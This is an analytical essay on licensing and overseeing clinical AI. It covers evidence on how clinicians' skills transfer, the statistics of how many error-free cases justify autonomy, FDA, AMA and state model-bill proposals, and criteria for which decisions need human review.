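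This was sensible management, but it means the studies can't show how well an orthopaedic surgeon would run a ventilator. *Strengthening the ICUs' human resource‐related responses to Covid‐19*, a review of the pandemic's first year, found no high-quality evidence that moving staff into intensive care roles outside their normal scope succeeds. It cites advice that such staff should work independently only after they have been assessed as competent.

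### What does passing an exam predict?

Medical licensing relies on skills carrying over from exam questions and simulated patients to real patients. Robyn Tamblyn in Canada and John Norcini in the US have led studies that linked higher exam scores to better care later in a doctor's career. This supports the use of exams, but such studies can't show that the knowledge tested caused the better care, because doctors with high scores may also be more diligent or get jobs at better hospitals.

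Such a link is compatible with case specificity because a long exam averages out much of the variation between cases. Suppose an exam has 100 cases, with a correlation of 0.2 between scores on any two. The total score would have a correlation of 0.96 with the total from another 100 cases of the same kind, but only 0.44 with the score on a single new case. An exam can therefore predict a doctor's average performance well without reliably predicting what she will do for the next patient. Both correlations would be lower for later care, because real patients differ from exam cases in more ways than exam cases differ from each other.

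People who fail an exam don't go on to practise, so researchers have no data on the care they would have given. This can make the exam seem less predictive than it is, and it means nobody knows how much harm the pass mark prevents.

AJMC's *Higher Patient Mortality Rates for First-Year Hospitalists* (2017) reports that patients of hospitalists in their first year of practice were more likely to die, both in hospital and within 30 days, than patients of more experienced hospitalists. The change from supervised training to independent work could explain the difference, but so could weaker doctors leaving after a year or new doctors getting the least popular shifts. The article suggests that new hospitalists may need more support.

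### Do clinicians know when they are out of their depth?

When a clinician's skills transfer poorly, the danger is smaller if she notices and asks for help. In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) describe an ideal clinician, who is confident when she is right and doubtful when she is wrong, and so looks things up only when she needs to. An overconfident clinician may not look, and her error can then reach the patient.

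Meyer and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study, which CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* discusses. They recruited 118 US general internists from an online community and gave each four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received the history, then the physical examination, then general test results and finally definitive test results. At each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

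| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

On harder cases, physicians' accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while their confidence fell by less than one point. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, told CRICO that the physicians' certainty should have been very low on the hardest cases but was very high.

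The physicians asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they may have sensed a problem that their confidence ratings didn't show. A confidence rating of 6.4 also isn't the same as expecting to be right 64% of the time. The researchers used only two hard cases, which nearly everyone got wrong. Cases like these are good for exposing overconfidence, but they don't show how often it occurs in an ordinary clinic.

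Still, the result counts against any plan that relies on reviewers to recognise their own limits. Goodman and Morgan doubt that current AI systems can identify when to hand a case to a doctor, and Meyer's results raise the same doubt about when doctors will hand a case to a specialist. If an AI approves a renewal for a patient with a rare kidney disease, a reviewer who doesn't know the disease may approve it too, and feel almost as sure as she does about a routine case.

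Asking clinicians to think again may not correct their diagnostic errors. Earlier experiments found that reflection can help when researchers control how people reflect. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) let doctors choose which diagnoses to reconsider, and concluded that a second look is not enough. Doctors who choose what to recheck will probably skip the cases where they are wrongly confident. A clinic could avoid relying on their confidence by naming in advance the cases that need a specialist, such as any renewal of an anti-clotting drug for a patient with kidney disease.

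### Which kinds of transfer are strong, weak or unmeasured?

| Kind of transfer | Strength | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| From a simulator to a similar operation | Fairly strong | Small trials, and some found only better speed or efficiency |
| From one hospital or practice to another, in the same job | Strong on average | Temporary doctors may get easier patients, and colleagues support them |
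| From one country to another, after selection and retraining | Strong | The doctors whom the system rejected are missing |
| From one diagnostic problem to another | Weak | Part of the variation is measurement noise |
| From recent operations at one hospital to results at another | Weak | Surgeons choose where to operate, and the data are from the 1990s |
| From one specialty to another, without support | Mostly unmeasured | Hospitals avoid it, and the COVID-19 studies are small |

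Of the studies here, only the simulator trials rule out selection through random assignment. In the observational studies, selection usually makes transfer look better than it is. Hospitals hire temporary doctors who already do the job, licensing authorities keep out foreign graduates who fail, and managers in the pandemic gave people tasks close to their own. Support from colleagues also makes transfer look better, since a temporary doctor can ask the ward pharmacist about a dose and an experienced nurse may catch a mistake before it happens.

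The support that temporary doctors get on a hospital ward should count in judging whether patients are safe, because it is part of real care. But a physician who approves AI renewals alone from a queue has much less support, so the good results of temporary hospital doctors don't show that she will review unfamiliar cases well.

The evidence doesn't show that an AI would do better either. To compare the two directly, researchers would give physicians and a specific version of an AI the same unfamiliar cases, with the same records and the same chance to ask for help. They would count the errors each made and how often each asked for help when it was about to make one. They would also need a group of physicians who reviewed the AI's answers. Without this comparison, any claim that clinicians handle unfamiliar cases more or less safely than AI is an assumption.

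## Should AI be tested and licensed as clinicians are?

AI should go through some of the same stages as clinicians, especially supervised practice at a specific task, but passing clinicians' exams is much weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. Medicine also relies on more than exams. Even long after doctors qualify, hospitals restrict and monitor them when they take on new work. Several current proposals copy these stages for AI, but they mostly leave open how many supervised cases are enough. A task where errors can kill requires thousands.

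### The parity argument

The argument for treating AI like clinicians is one of consistency:

1. Clinicians' skills carry over imperfectly to new work, and nobody can reliably predict which cases a particular clinician will get wrong.
2. Clinicians nevertheless practise without case-by-case review once they have passed exams and completed supervised training.
3. Equivalent tests give equally good evidence that an AI is safe.
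4. Therefore an AI that passes them should also practise without case-by-case review.

The evidence on case specificity and overconfidence supports the first premise. If unpredictability on new work disqualified AI, it would disqualify many physicians too. But the need to treat them consistently doesn't determine which practice should change. Someone who thinks clinicians and AI are equally unpredictable could conclude that clinicians need more checking, which may be right for rare, dangerous cases.

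The third premise is the weakest, because a model differs from a clinician in ways that affect what a test is worth.

#### Differences that count against AI

An exam predicts a doctor's later care partly because people with medical knowledge usually have other clinical skills too. Someone who can answer hundreds of questions about kidney disease has normally spent years on wards, where she also learned to take a history and to notice when a patient looks ill. A model can have the knowledge without those skills. Bean and colleagues showed that a high exam score doesn't mean a model can help members of the public. Researchers would have to establish separately that an exam predicts a model's clinical performance. Models may also have seen the questions in training, which the FDA lists among the problems with public benchmarks, according to Innolitics.

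A model's errors also repeat wherever it is used. A doctor who wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy endangers her own patients, while an AI with the same fault endangers pregnant patients at every clinic that uses it. Second opinions are also less useful when both come from the same AI. If two physicians each miss a disease in 10% of patients who have it, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1%. If two clinics use the same AI, which also misses 10% and always fails on the same patients, both will miss it in 10%. The real difference is probably smaller, because physicians learn from the same textbooks and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

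Physicians have a reason to be careful because carelessness can lose them their licence, income and reputation. These penalties can't deter an AI, so a regulator has to penalise the company behind it. That works only if the company pays for enough of the harm, but Doctronic's original terms of service tried to exclude liability for malpractice.

Finally, a clinician's skills usually change slowly, but a company can replace an AI model between one patient and the next. A licence for AI would therefore have to apply to a specific version, and somebody would have to decide how much retesting each update needs.

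#### Differences that favour AI

A company can test an AI on thousands of cases in a day, including emergencies that a trainee might not see for years. It can also repeat a case with one detail changed, such as the patient's age or race, to check whether the answer changes, whereas a human candidate would remember the earlier version.

Copies of the same version of a clinical AI behave alike on average, so a test at one clinic is evidence about how the software will perform at another, if the patients and records are similar. A hospital can't learn how one doctor will perform by testing another. If someone finds a fault in an AI, the company can correct it in every copy, or a regulator can stop all the copies at once.

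Judging the AI's answers takes much more work than running the test cases. If a clinician needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 answers will take 500 hours.

### How medicine limits clinicians who take on new work

The parity argument's second premise leaves out much of how medicine works. US teaching hospitals reduce supervision of trainees task by task. At first a senior physician is in the room. Later she is elsewhere but can come if called, and eventually she reviews the trainee's work afterwards. A trainee may be allowed to put in a drip alone but still need a supervisor beside him for a lumbar puncture.

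Medicare's payment rules allow this kind of graded supervision in some primary care teaching clinics. Trainees with more than six months' experience may see patients with simpler problems, which could include renewing lisinopril, without a senior physician in the room. The senior physician may supervise at most four trainees at a time, must stay close by with no other duties, and must review each visit during it or immediately afterwards.

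These limits continue after a doctor is fully licensed. A US medical licence legally covers almost all of medicine, but each hospital decides which procedures a doctor may perform there by granting permissions called privileges. A general surgeon might have privileges for gallbladder and hernia operations but not for heart surgery, and the hospital reviews them every few years. The Joint Commission has long expected hospitals to evaluate a doctor more closely after granting a new privilege. One method is proctoring, in which an experienced colleague watches the first few cases and reports on them. A surgeon who has removed prostates by open surgery for twenty years may still need a proctor for her first robotic operations.

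So clinicians don't go straight from an exam to unreviewed work of every kind. But these limits leave a large gap, because hospital privileges apply only at the hospital that grants them. A doctor in her own office, or one who approves prescription renewals for an online company, can take on unfamiliar problems with little to restrain her except her judgment and the risk of a lawsuit.

A narrow intended use is the closest thing AI has to a clinician's privileges, and staged autonomy is the equivalent of graded supervision. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three levels of autonomy in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. At the lowest, the AI only flags possible problems. Once there is enough evidence that it is reliable, it may recommend actions, but people still review its output. It may act directly only after convincing evidence of safe and stable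 behaviour, and then only within a defined task and under continued supervision. This is a framework for designers and does not replace a trial comparing staged autonomy with other arrangements.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Each step towards autonomy requires somebody to decide that the AI's record is good enough. Suppose its true error rate is p and its errors on different cases are independent. The chance that n cases in a row contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can rule out that error rate with 95% confidence. The highest rate she can't rule out is the one for which:

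(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Cases in a row without an error | Highest error rate the tester can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The figure for five cases comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut fails when n is very small.

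If Doctronic's physicians checked 250 renewals and found no errors, that would show an error rate below about 1.2%. At 1.2%, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 errors. The company would need about 3,000 renewals without an error to show a rate below one in 1,000. If the physicians found one error, 250 renewals would only show a rate below 1.9%, and the company would need about 4,700 to show a rate below one in 1,000.

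Hospitals require far less evidence from surgeons. Five error-free operations under a proctor rule out only error rates above 45%. Hospitals can accept so few because they already know a good deal about the surgeon, including how she did in similar operations, and have some evidence that this kind of skill carries over. A company that wanted to test its AI on equally few cases would need equally good evidence that the AI's skill carries over. Doctronic's study of urgent-care diagnosis didn't provide that evidence.

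#### Errors that the reviewer misses

The 3/n rule holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share c of errors, finding none in n cases limits the rate of detected errors to 3/n, so the true error rate could be as high as 3/(cn). If they catch half, 250 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below 2.4%.

When a mistake happens because neither the AI nor the physician can see a hospital letter, the physician will almost never catch it. Even 30,000 renewals with no detected mistakes would therefore provide almost no evidence about how often this kind of mistake happens.

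#### Cases unlike those in the test

The rule also holds only for cases like those tested. Suppose an AI wrongly renews lisinopril for 30% of patients whose kidneys are failing and makes mistakes with 0.1% of other patients. If 2% of the patients in the test have failing kidneys, the overall error rate is 0.7%, and the AI has a 17% chance of making no errors in 250 cases. If the company then offers the service at a clinic for older people, where 20% of patients have failing kidneys, the error rate there will be about 6%, five times the limit that the error-free test seemed to establish.

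The arithmetic was correct, but the test included only about five patients with failing kidneys. Five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45% in that group. The test sets no upper limit on the error rate for kinds of patients it didn't include, and its results don't carry over to a new version of the model unless the company can show that the change doesn't affect the task.

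Testing the AI separately on high-risk patient groups would help. To show an error rate below 1% among patients with failing kidneys, the company would need about 300 such patients. It could wait for them to appear among about 15,000 ordinary requests, or collect suitable cases from hospital records.

### Proposals to license AI

#### AI as an advanced practitioner

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, discuss the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. They think independent practice "may still be a stretch". But they argue that a licence would regulate general-purpose models more reliably than the FDA's device rules, which they say fit such models badly. The FDA has used those rules to clear more than 1,000 AI tools, most of them narrow.

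This licence is modelled on the one for advanced practitioners, such as nurse practitioners. It would allow an AI to do some tasks fairly freely and others only with a clinician's approval.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye agree, in an editorial published alongside the proposal (*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*), that licensing would be more flexible than current rules and would allow continuous evaluation. They also think language models make errors similar to people's, such as lapses of judgment. But somebody would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before its release, so they expect some central regulation will remain necessary. They leave open who would be liable for the AI's mistakes and whether licensing bodies could acquire enough expertise in AI.

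#### A federal licence with an exam and a residency

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a more detailed plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. Emanuel also led the August essay which argued that physicians would make superior AI worse. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explains the plan with the example of an AI that provides primary care at a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians:

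1. The AI takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It then works under supervision at the health centre, as a doctor does in residency. Clinicians review its cases, and it must perform adequately over a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
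4. The licence lasts one or two years, with continuous monitoring, and the AI must qualify again for renewal.

The exam threshold is stricter than the one for people, half of whom score below the median. But it would probably exclude few leading models, because models such as OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, already did well on written exam questions. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the supervised period. The interview gives no number of patients for that period. At 20 visits a day, the health centre would need 150 working days to reach 3,000 cases. It would also need clinicians to review them, and the lack of clinicians is the reason for using the AI. Reviewers could work remotely, but they would know less about the patients and local services.

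Bergman argues that the benefit justifies this effort. AI that helps clinicians can add only as much capacity as they can supervise, while AI that handles a defined part of care alone can reach places without doctors. This is a strong reason to look for tasks that AI can safely do alone, but a shortage of doctors doesn't make an untested AI safe.

The plan would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department, funded by developers' fees. Its certification would bind the states, but they would keep control over matters such as scope of practice and enforcement. Bergman also wants each health system to test the AI on its own patients, and cites the Epic sepsis model as the reason. Bressman would accept either a new office or a stronger role for the FDA. Until Congress acts, he wants states to agree on clear standards instead of letting developers set the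 terms.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA is considering a similar approach within device regulation. It asked 26 questions in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. According to its web page, the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

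The FDA's discussion paper includes a version of the parity argument. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the FDA reasons that clinicians take structured assessments of their underlying knowledge and reasoning, not tests of every situation they might meet. The agency argues that a device should likewise be tested on its main abilities, because nobody can test every possible conversation. This claim is narrower than the parity argument because it concerns how to test a device, not whether a device that passes can work without review.

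#### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving neutral information, to urging the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples.

| What the device does | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
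|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not lower its score. Functions for patients might score higher than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output. Unnecessary escalation would also count as a harm, so a device that sent everyone to hospital would not pass.

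An AI that renews lisinopril prescriptions with full independence is hard to place on the grid, because a mistake would have mild consequences for most patients but could have severe ones for someone whose kidneys are failing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, complains that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on the grid. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around categories instead of risks.

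#### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

Before selling a device, developers would first test the finished product, including its instructions and guardrails, without involving patients. The FDA proposes ten elements in four groups, and developers would choose among them based on the device's risk and intended use.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task, and expressing uncertainty |
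| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency when users rephrase a question or talk for a long time, and performance across groups of patients |
| Independent action | Planning, noticing when a software tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

The test of whether an AI stays within its permitted task applies to the case of the woman who feels dizzy and asks whether to halve her lisinopril. The AI would fail if it changed her dose, but it could also fail if it refused to discuss her dizziness, because the FDA counts excessive refusal as an error.

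Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

1. They run the device on information from past patients.
2. They run it alongside current care but hide its output from the people treating the patients.
3. They have trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. They conduct a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

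These methods would expose different faults. An actor playing a patient could hide a recent hospital stay to see whether the AI asks about it. A test on past patients could reveal the same fault only if the graders had the hospital letter. The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study.

When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters because a median clinician without the hospital letter would also approve the lisinopril renewal. A language model could also grade the answers if it were independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. This would save clinicians many hours, but a grader prone to the same mistakes as the device would miss them. The FDA also asks how many cases such tests need. The 3/n rule gives a minimum for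 showing that serious errors are rare.

The Chamber objects to testing for general "competency" and wants developers to show how well a device performs each task in its intended use. Its members have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the research on case specificity supports the Chamber on this point. A test of broad abilities can help a developer find faults, but developers need evidence from a particular use to show that a device works for it.

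#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for changes in performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, calls this trade-off the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company.

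Monitoring is necessary for software that keeps changing, but it finds errors only after they have reached patients. Accepting that risk is easier to defend for a minor condition such as poison ivy than for an emergency such as stroke.

The FDA has begun to try something similar. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

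A developer could use its original test results as a baseline and repeat the tests after each update. The FDA could also approve a plan for certain changes in advance, so that the company wouldn't need a new application each time. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this is harder when another company supplies the underlying model, because the supplier may change it on its own initiative. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates, but recognises that they have little incentive to do so.

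#### What happens next

The agency received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington thinks this could take months or years.

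Meanwhile, companies can use the existing rules. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that uses a language model under clinicians' supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the care. This design lets the developer test the protocol exhaustively instead of relying on the language model's medical judgment.

### The AMA's framework

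The AMA released its own framework on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that an AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through continued good performance. Kallur summarises the four questions that it recommends health-care providers ask:

1. What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
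2. What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may the AI do, and what oversight does it need?
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Providers should return to the questions about evidence and oversight as they monitor the AI. The framework is not binding, and Kallur's summary includes no error rate or number of cases that would justify less oversight. A clinic could answer all four questions carefully and still stop reviewing renewals after 250 cases.

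Rittenberg and colleagues left open how to assign responsibility, but the framework would divide it according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By this standard, a physician with 18 seconds to approve a renewal should bear less of the blame than the clinic that set her schedule.

### A model bill for the states

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, is a model bill that any US state could adopt. ALEC, an organisation that writes model laws for state legislators, has posted a draft with largely the same text, called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if the organisation's board approves it.

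The bill would license the company that runs the AI, not the AI itself, so the state would have somebody to discipline. The type of licence would depend on how independently the AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. An AI that renewed lisinopril without a physician would need the licence for full autonomy. It could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances, and patients would have to acknowledge that no human routinely oversees their care.

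New licences would normally be provisional for two years. During that time, the state could limit the company to certain places, conditions or numbers of patients, and could require physicians to review a set number of cases. The company would receive a full licence if its AI met "human benchmarks" and the agreed safety standards. The company could apply for the full licence earlier if its AI had clearly met them.

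These stages resemble the supervised training of doctors, but other parts of the bill weaken them. Its definitions don't include "human benchmarks", so a state could choose a demanding comparison or an easy one. The state could adopt new general rules or benchmarks that materially restricted the AI's scope only if six of the nine members of an advisory board voted for them. It would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy. Device law, by contrast, usually requires a company to provide evidence of safety before sale. The bill would often require the state to show danger instead, and much of the evidence would exist only after patients had used the AI.

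If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, or 120 if the case needed a full ethics review, the applicant would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days. The company would only have to swear that it met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting.

The bill also reverses the usual order of medical training, in which trainees start with simpler patients. Its limits on where the AI can be used and how many patients it can see would not apply to patients who consent and have a physician's referral or attestation that they have, for example, a life-threatening illness or several chronic conditions. These patients may gain the most from quicker care, but mistakes are also most dangerous for them. The state could still require physicians to review their cases.

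The Cicero Institute argues that the shortage of doctors already harms patients, and that people will use unregulated AI if states don't offer a legal route. The use of ChatGPT Health makes the second point plausible. But the bill doesn't fully deal with software that changes overnight. Companies would have to keep a record of every version of their AI for two years, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. The requirement doesn't cover parts that the company can't access, such as another company's language model, which makes the medical judgment in many clinical AI systems.

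## Which clinical decisions should require human review?

A clinical decision should require human review when a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm and a reviewer has a real chance of catching it first. By that standard, stopping life-sustaining treatment always needs a human decision, while reporting a normal chest X-ray often doesn't need a radiologist. Renewing a blood-pressure drug and giving emergency advice by phone fall in between. Some decisions also need a person for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a patient's right to appeal.

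### Five criteria

AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* call for more human oversight where the potential harm is greater. Severity is also one of the two scales in the FDA's discussion paper, and some members of the public quoted in *Cautious optimism*, a study of attitudes to medical AI, would let AI work alone only when the stakes are low. Basing review on severity focuses clinicians' limited time where their corrections matter most, but it can require reviews that nobody could carry out. For example, the software in an automated insulin pump may change the dose every few minutes, day and night. Too much insulin can kill, but no doctor could approve each change. Designers instead limit how much insulin the pump can give and have it sound an alarm when blood sugar falls.

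Reversibility matters because it sets the deadline for review. *Is Your Clinical AI Failing?*, by the software company Maruti Techlabs, recommends placing human oversight at the point where an error becomes irreversible. This is a vendor's blog post, but *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* makes a related point, that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI's decision. A physician can cancel a wrong prescription renewal until the patient takes the first tablet. The criterion works badly when people could reverse an error but don't know about it. If a clinic's AI wrongly clears a patient of tuberculosis, the clinic could call her back, but nobody there knows she is ill, so she goes untreated and may infect her family.

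*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clinicians review cases outside an AI's tested scope. Its example is COBIx, software that classifies biopsies from the large bowel. The developers did not train COBIx to detect graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body, so a pathologist would read biopsies from patients who might have it. This makes sense because good results on tested cases are weak evidence that an AI will do well on others. But the reviewer may also lack experience with such cases. For example, a general physician who has never treated a patient's rare kidney disease may approve a prescription renewal without contributing any relevant knowledge.

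AMIA also wants reviewers to have expertise relevant to the decision, and the commentary summarised by Duke Health adds time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. A reviewer without these delays care without protecting anyone. But if review were required only where such reviewers were available, the hospitals with the fewest staff would be exempt, and a company could qualify for an exemption by cutting its own staff. A regulator could prevent that by granting exemptions only where the shortage predated the AI.

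Monitoring can replace some review if it reveals errors in time to act. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) reports on a workshop of health-system leaders, insurers, developers and officials, who favoured safety limits that tighten if harmful events increase. This approach suits an AI that adjusts blood-pressure drugs, because a home monitor shows whether the patient's pressure is too high or too low. Monitoring is a poor substitute for review when an error becomes obvious only after it has killed someone. For example, if an AI renews an anti-clotting drug for a woman with a stomach ulcer and she bleeds to death, monitoring may help protect later patients, but it detects the error too late to save her.

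No single criterion is enough, but together they help estimate how much harm review would prevent. How much a case differs from those the AI was tested on affects how often the AI errs. The reviewer's ability affects how many of those errors she catches and how often she overrides correct decisions. Severity determines how much each error matters, and reversibility and monitoring determine how much of the harm people could still prevent without her. On safety grounds, a regulator should require review only if it would prevent more harm than the delay and the reviewer's wrong overrides would cause.

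### Review triggered by the AI's own uncertainty

Many designs use the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases to escalate. Jia and colleagues propose these steps for COBIx:

1. The software rejects slides that are out of focus, folded or show the wrong tissue, and a pathologist reads them.
2. The AI classifies each remaining slide as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, and gives a confidence score. Developers calibrate the scores so that, for example, the AI is right about 90% of the time when the score is 0.9.
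3. A pathologist reads every slide with a low score, and can ask to see the AI's answer. She also reads every slide that the AI confidently calls abnormal, with its answer in front of her.
4. A confident normal result becomes the final report only if the endoscopist also saw nothing abnormal in the bowel.

Between 30% and 40% of these biopsies are normal, so the saving could be large. Jia and colleagues also cite a retrospective study of breast screening in which a similar division of work improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working without AI.

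The weakness is that an AI may be confident about cases unlike its training data. A typical classifier divides its confidence among its categories, none of which covers diseases missing from its training. COBIx therefore has to put a biopsy with graft-versus-host disease into one of its five categories, and it could give the biopsy a high score as normal. Neural networks are also known to be overconfident. Their scores still tend to be lower on wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, so they are useful for ranking cases, but a clinic shouldn't rely on them alone.

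A well-calibrated AI can still miss every case of a particular disease. Suppose an AI calls 1,000 biopsies normal with a score of 0.99, and 10 of them are abnormal, as the score implies. Its calibration would be the same whether those 10 errors were scattered at random or included every patient in the group who had graft-versus-host disease.

COBIx's design partly solves the problem by using information the AI lacks. If the endoscopist saw something abnormal, or the patient has had a transplant, a pathologist reads the slide however confident the AI is. A prescription service could send a renewal for human review whenever the patient had been in hospital in the past month. The renewal for the woman on lisinopril would then be reviewed even if she told the AI nothing had changed, as long as the service could see hospital admissions.

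Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes adding checks for missing context and ethical problems to the uncertainty score, but the framework has not been tested clinically. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, describes a simpler safeguard. Uncertain scans go to manual review, and staff can also send a radiologist any scan that doesn't seem to match the AI's output.

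### Reasons for review that don't depend on accuracy

An AI that made fewer mistakes than any physician would still make some, and patients need somebody to answer for the harm. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who is responsible, have a person reconsider the decision, and get a correction or remedy. This doesn't require a clinician to approve each decision beforehand. A hospital or company is better able to investigate and pay compensation than a physician who had 18 seconds to check the case.

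Patients may also want a human to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* reports that 92.3% of patients in an international survey thought an endoscopist's oversight of AI was necessary. That figure doesn't show how many would wait longer or pay more for this oversight. But a participant in PHTI's workshop said that some patients distrust the health system and may prefer to deal with AI directly.

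A right to opt out or appeal would serve both groups. If 30 of 1,000 patients ask for a human decision, clinicians handle 30 cases instead of 1,000. But *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative. Appeals also help only people who suspect a mistake. The woman on lisinopril got the renewal she asked for, so she has no reason to appeal.

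Some clinical decisions depend on what the patient values. One person with advanced cancer may accept months of harsh treatment to see a grandchild born, while another with the same scan results may prefer to spend the time at home. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's preferences and goals. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) likewise describes human oversight as a way to protect patients' values, which AI often overlooks. This gives reviewers a reason to talk with the patient, because the AI's output can't tell them more about the patient's wishes than the software was given.

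### Should some decisions always belong to humans?

*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* argues for "ethical redlines", decisions that must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. Exams can show that an AI is competent, but trust in medicine also depends on accountability and on the relationship between doctor and patient. A physician who harms someone can face a lawsuit, a disciplinary hearing or prosecution. In palliative care and mental health, the relationship is also part of the treatment. If a decision is reserved for these reasons, higher exam scores don't justify giving it to AI.

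The accountability argument for human review is weaker than it seems, because the law can hold a company responsible for its AI. The argument from relationships and values is stronger, but it applies to far fewer decisions. Few patients, for example, need a relationship with whoever reads their X-ray.

The main objection to reserving decisions for humans is that it leads to deaths where no clinician is available. Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted to compare AI with the care people actually get, which may be none. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes CAD4TB, software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and other countries where radiologists are scarce. Its makers designed it to work without a trained human reader. In an early test in Tanzania, published in 2014, it had an AUC of 0.84.

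Suppose 1,000 people in a rural district need a chest X-ray, 100 of them have tuberculosis, and the only available clinician has time to check 200 images. If she must check every image, only 200 people can be screened, and the programme will find about 19 cases, assuming she and the AI together detect 95%. If the AI reads all 1,000 images alone and detects 80% of cases, it will find 80. Mandatory review would make the readings more accurate for the 200 people screened, but leave about 61 more people with undiagnosed tuberculosis.

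Brown and Yamoah object that patients in these programmes often don't know that software has read their X-ray, and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it. They want patients to be told about the AI, to get an explanation they can understand, and to have access to a human who can override it. Reviewing images only on request would take far less of the clinician's time than reviewing all 1,000.

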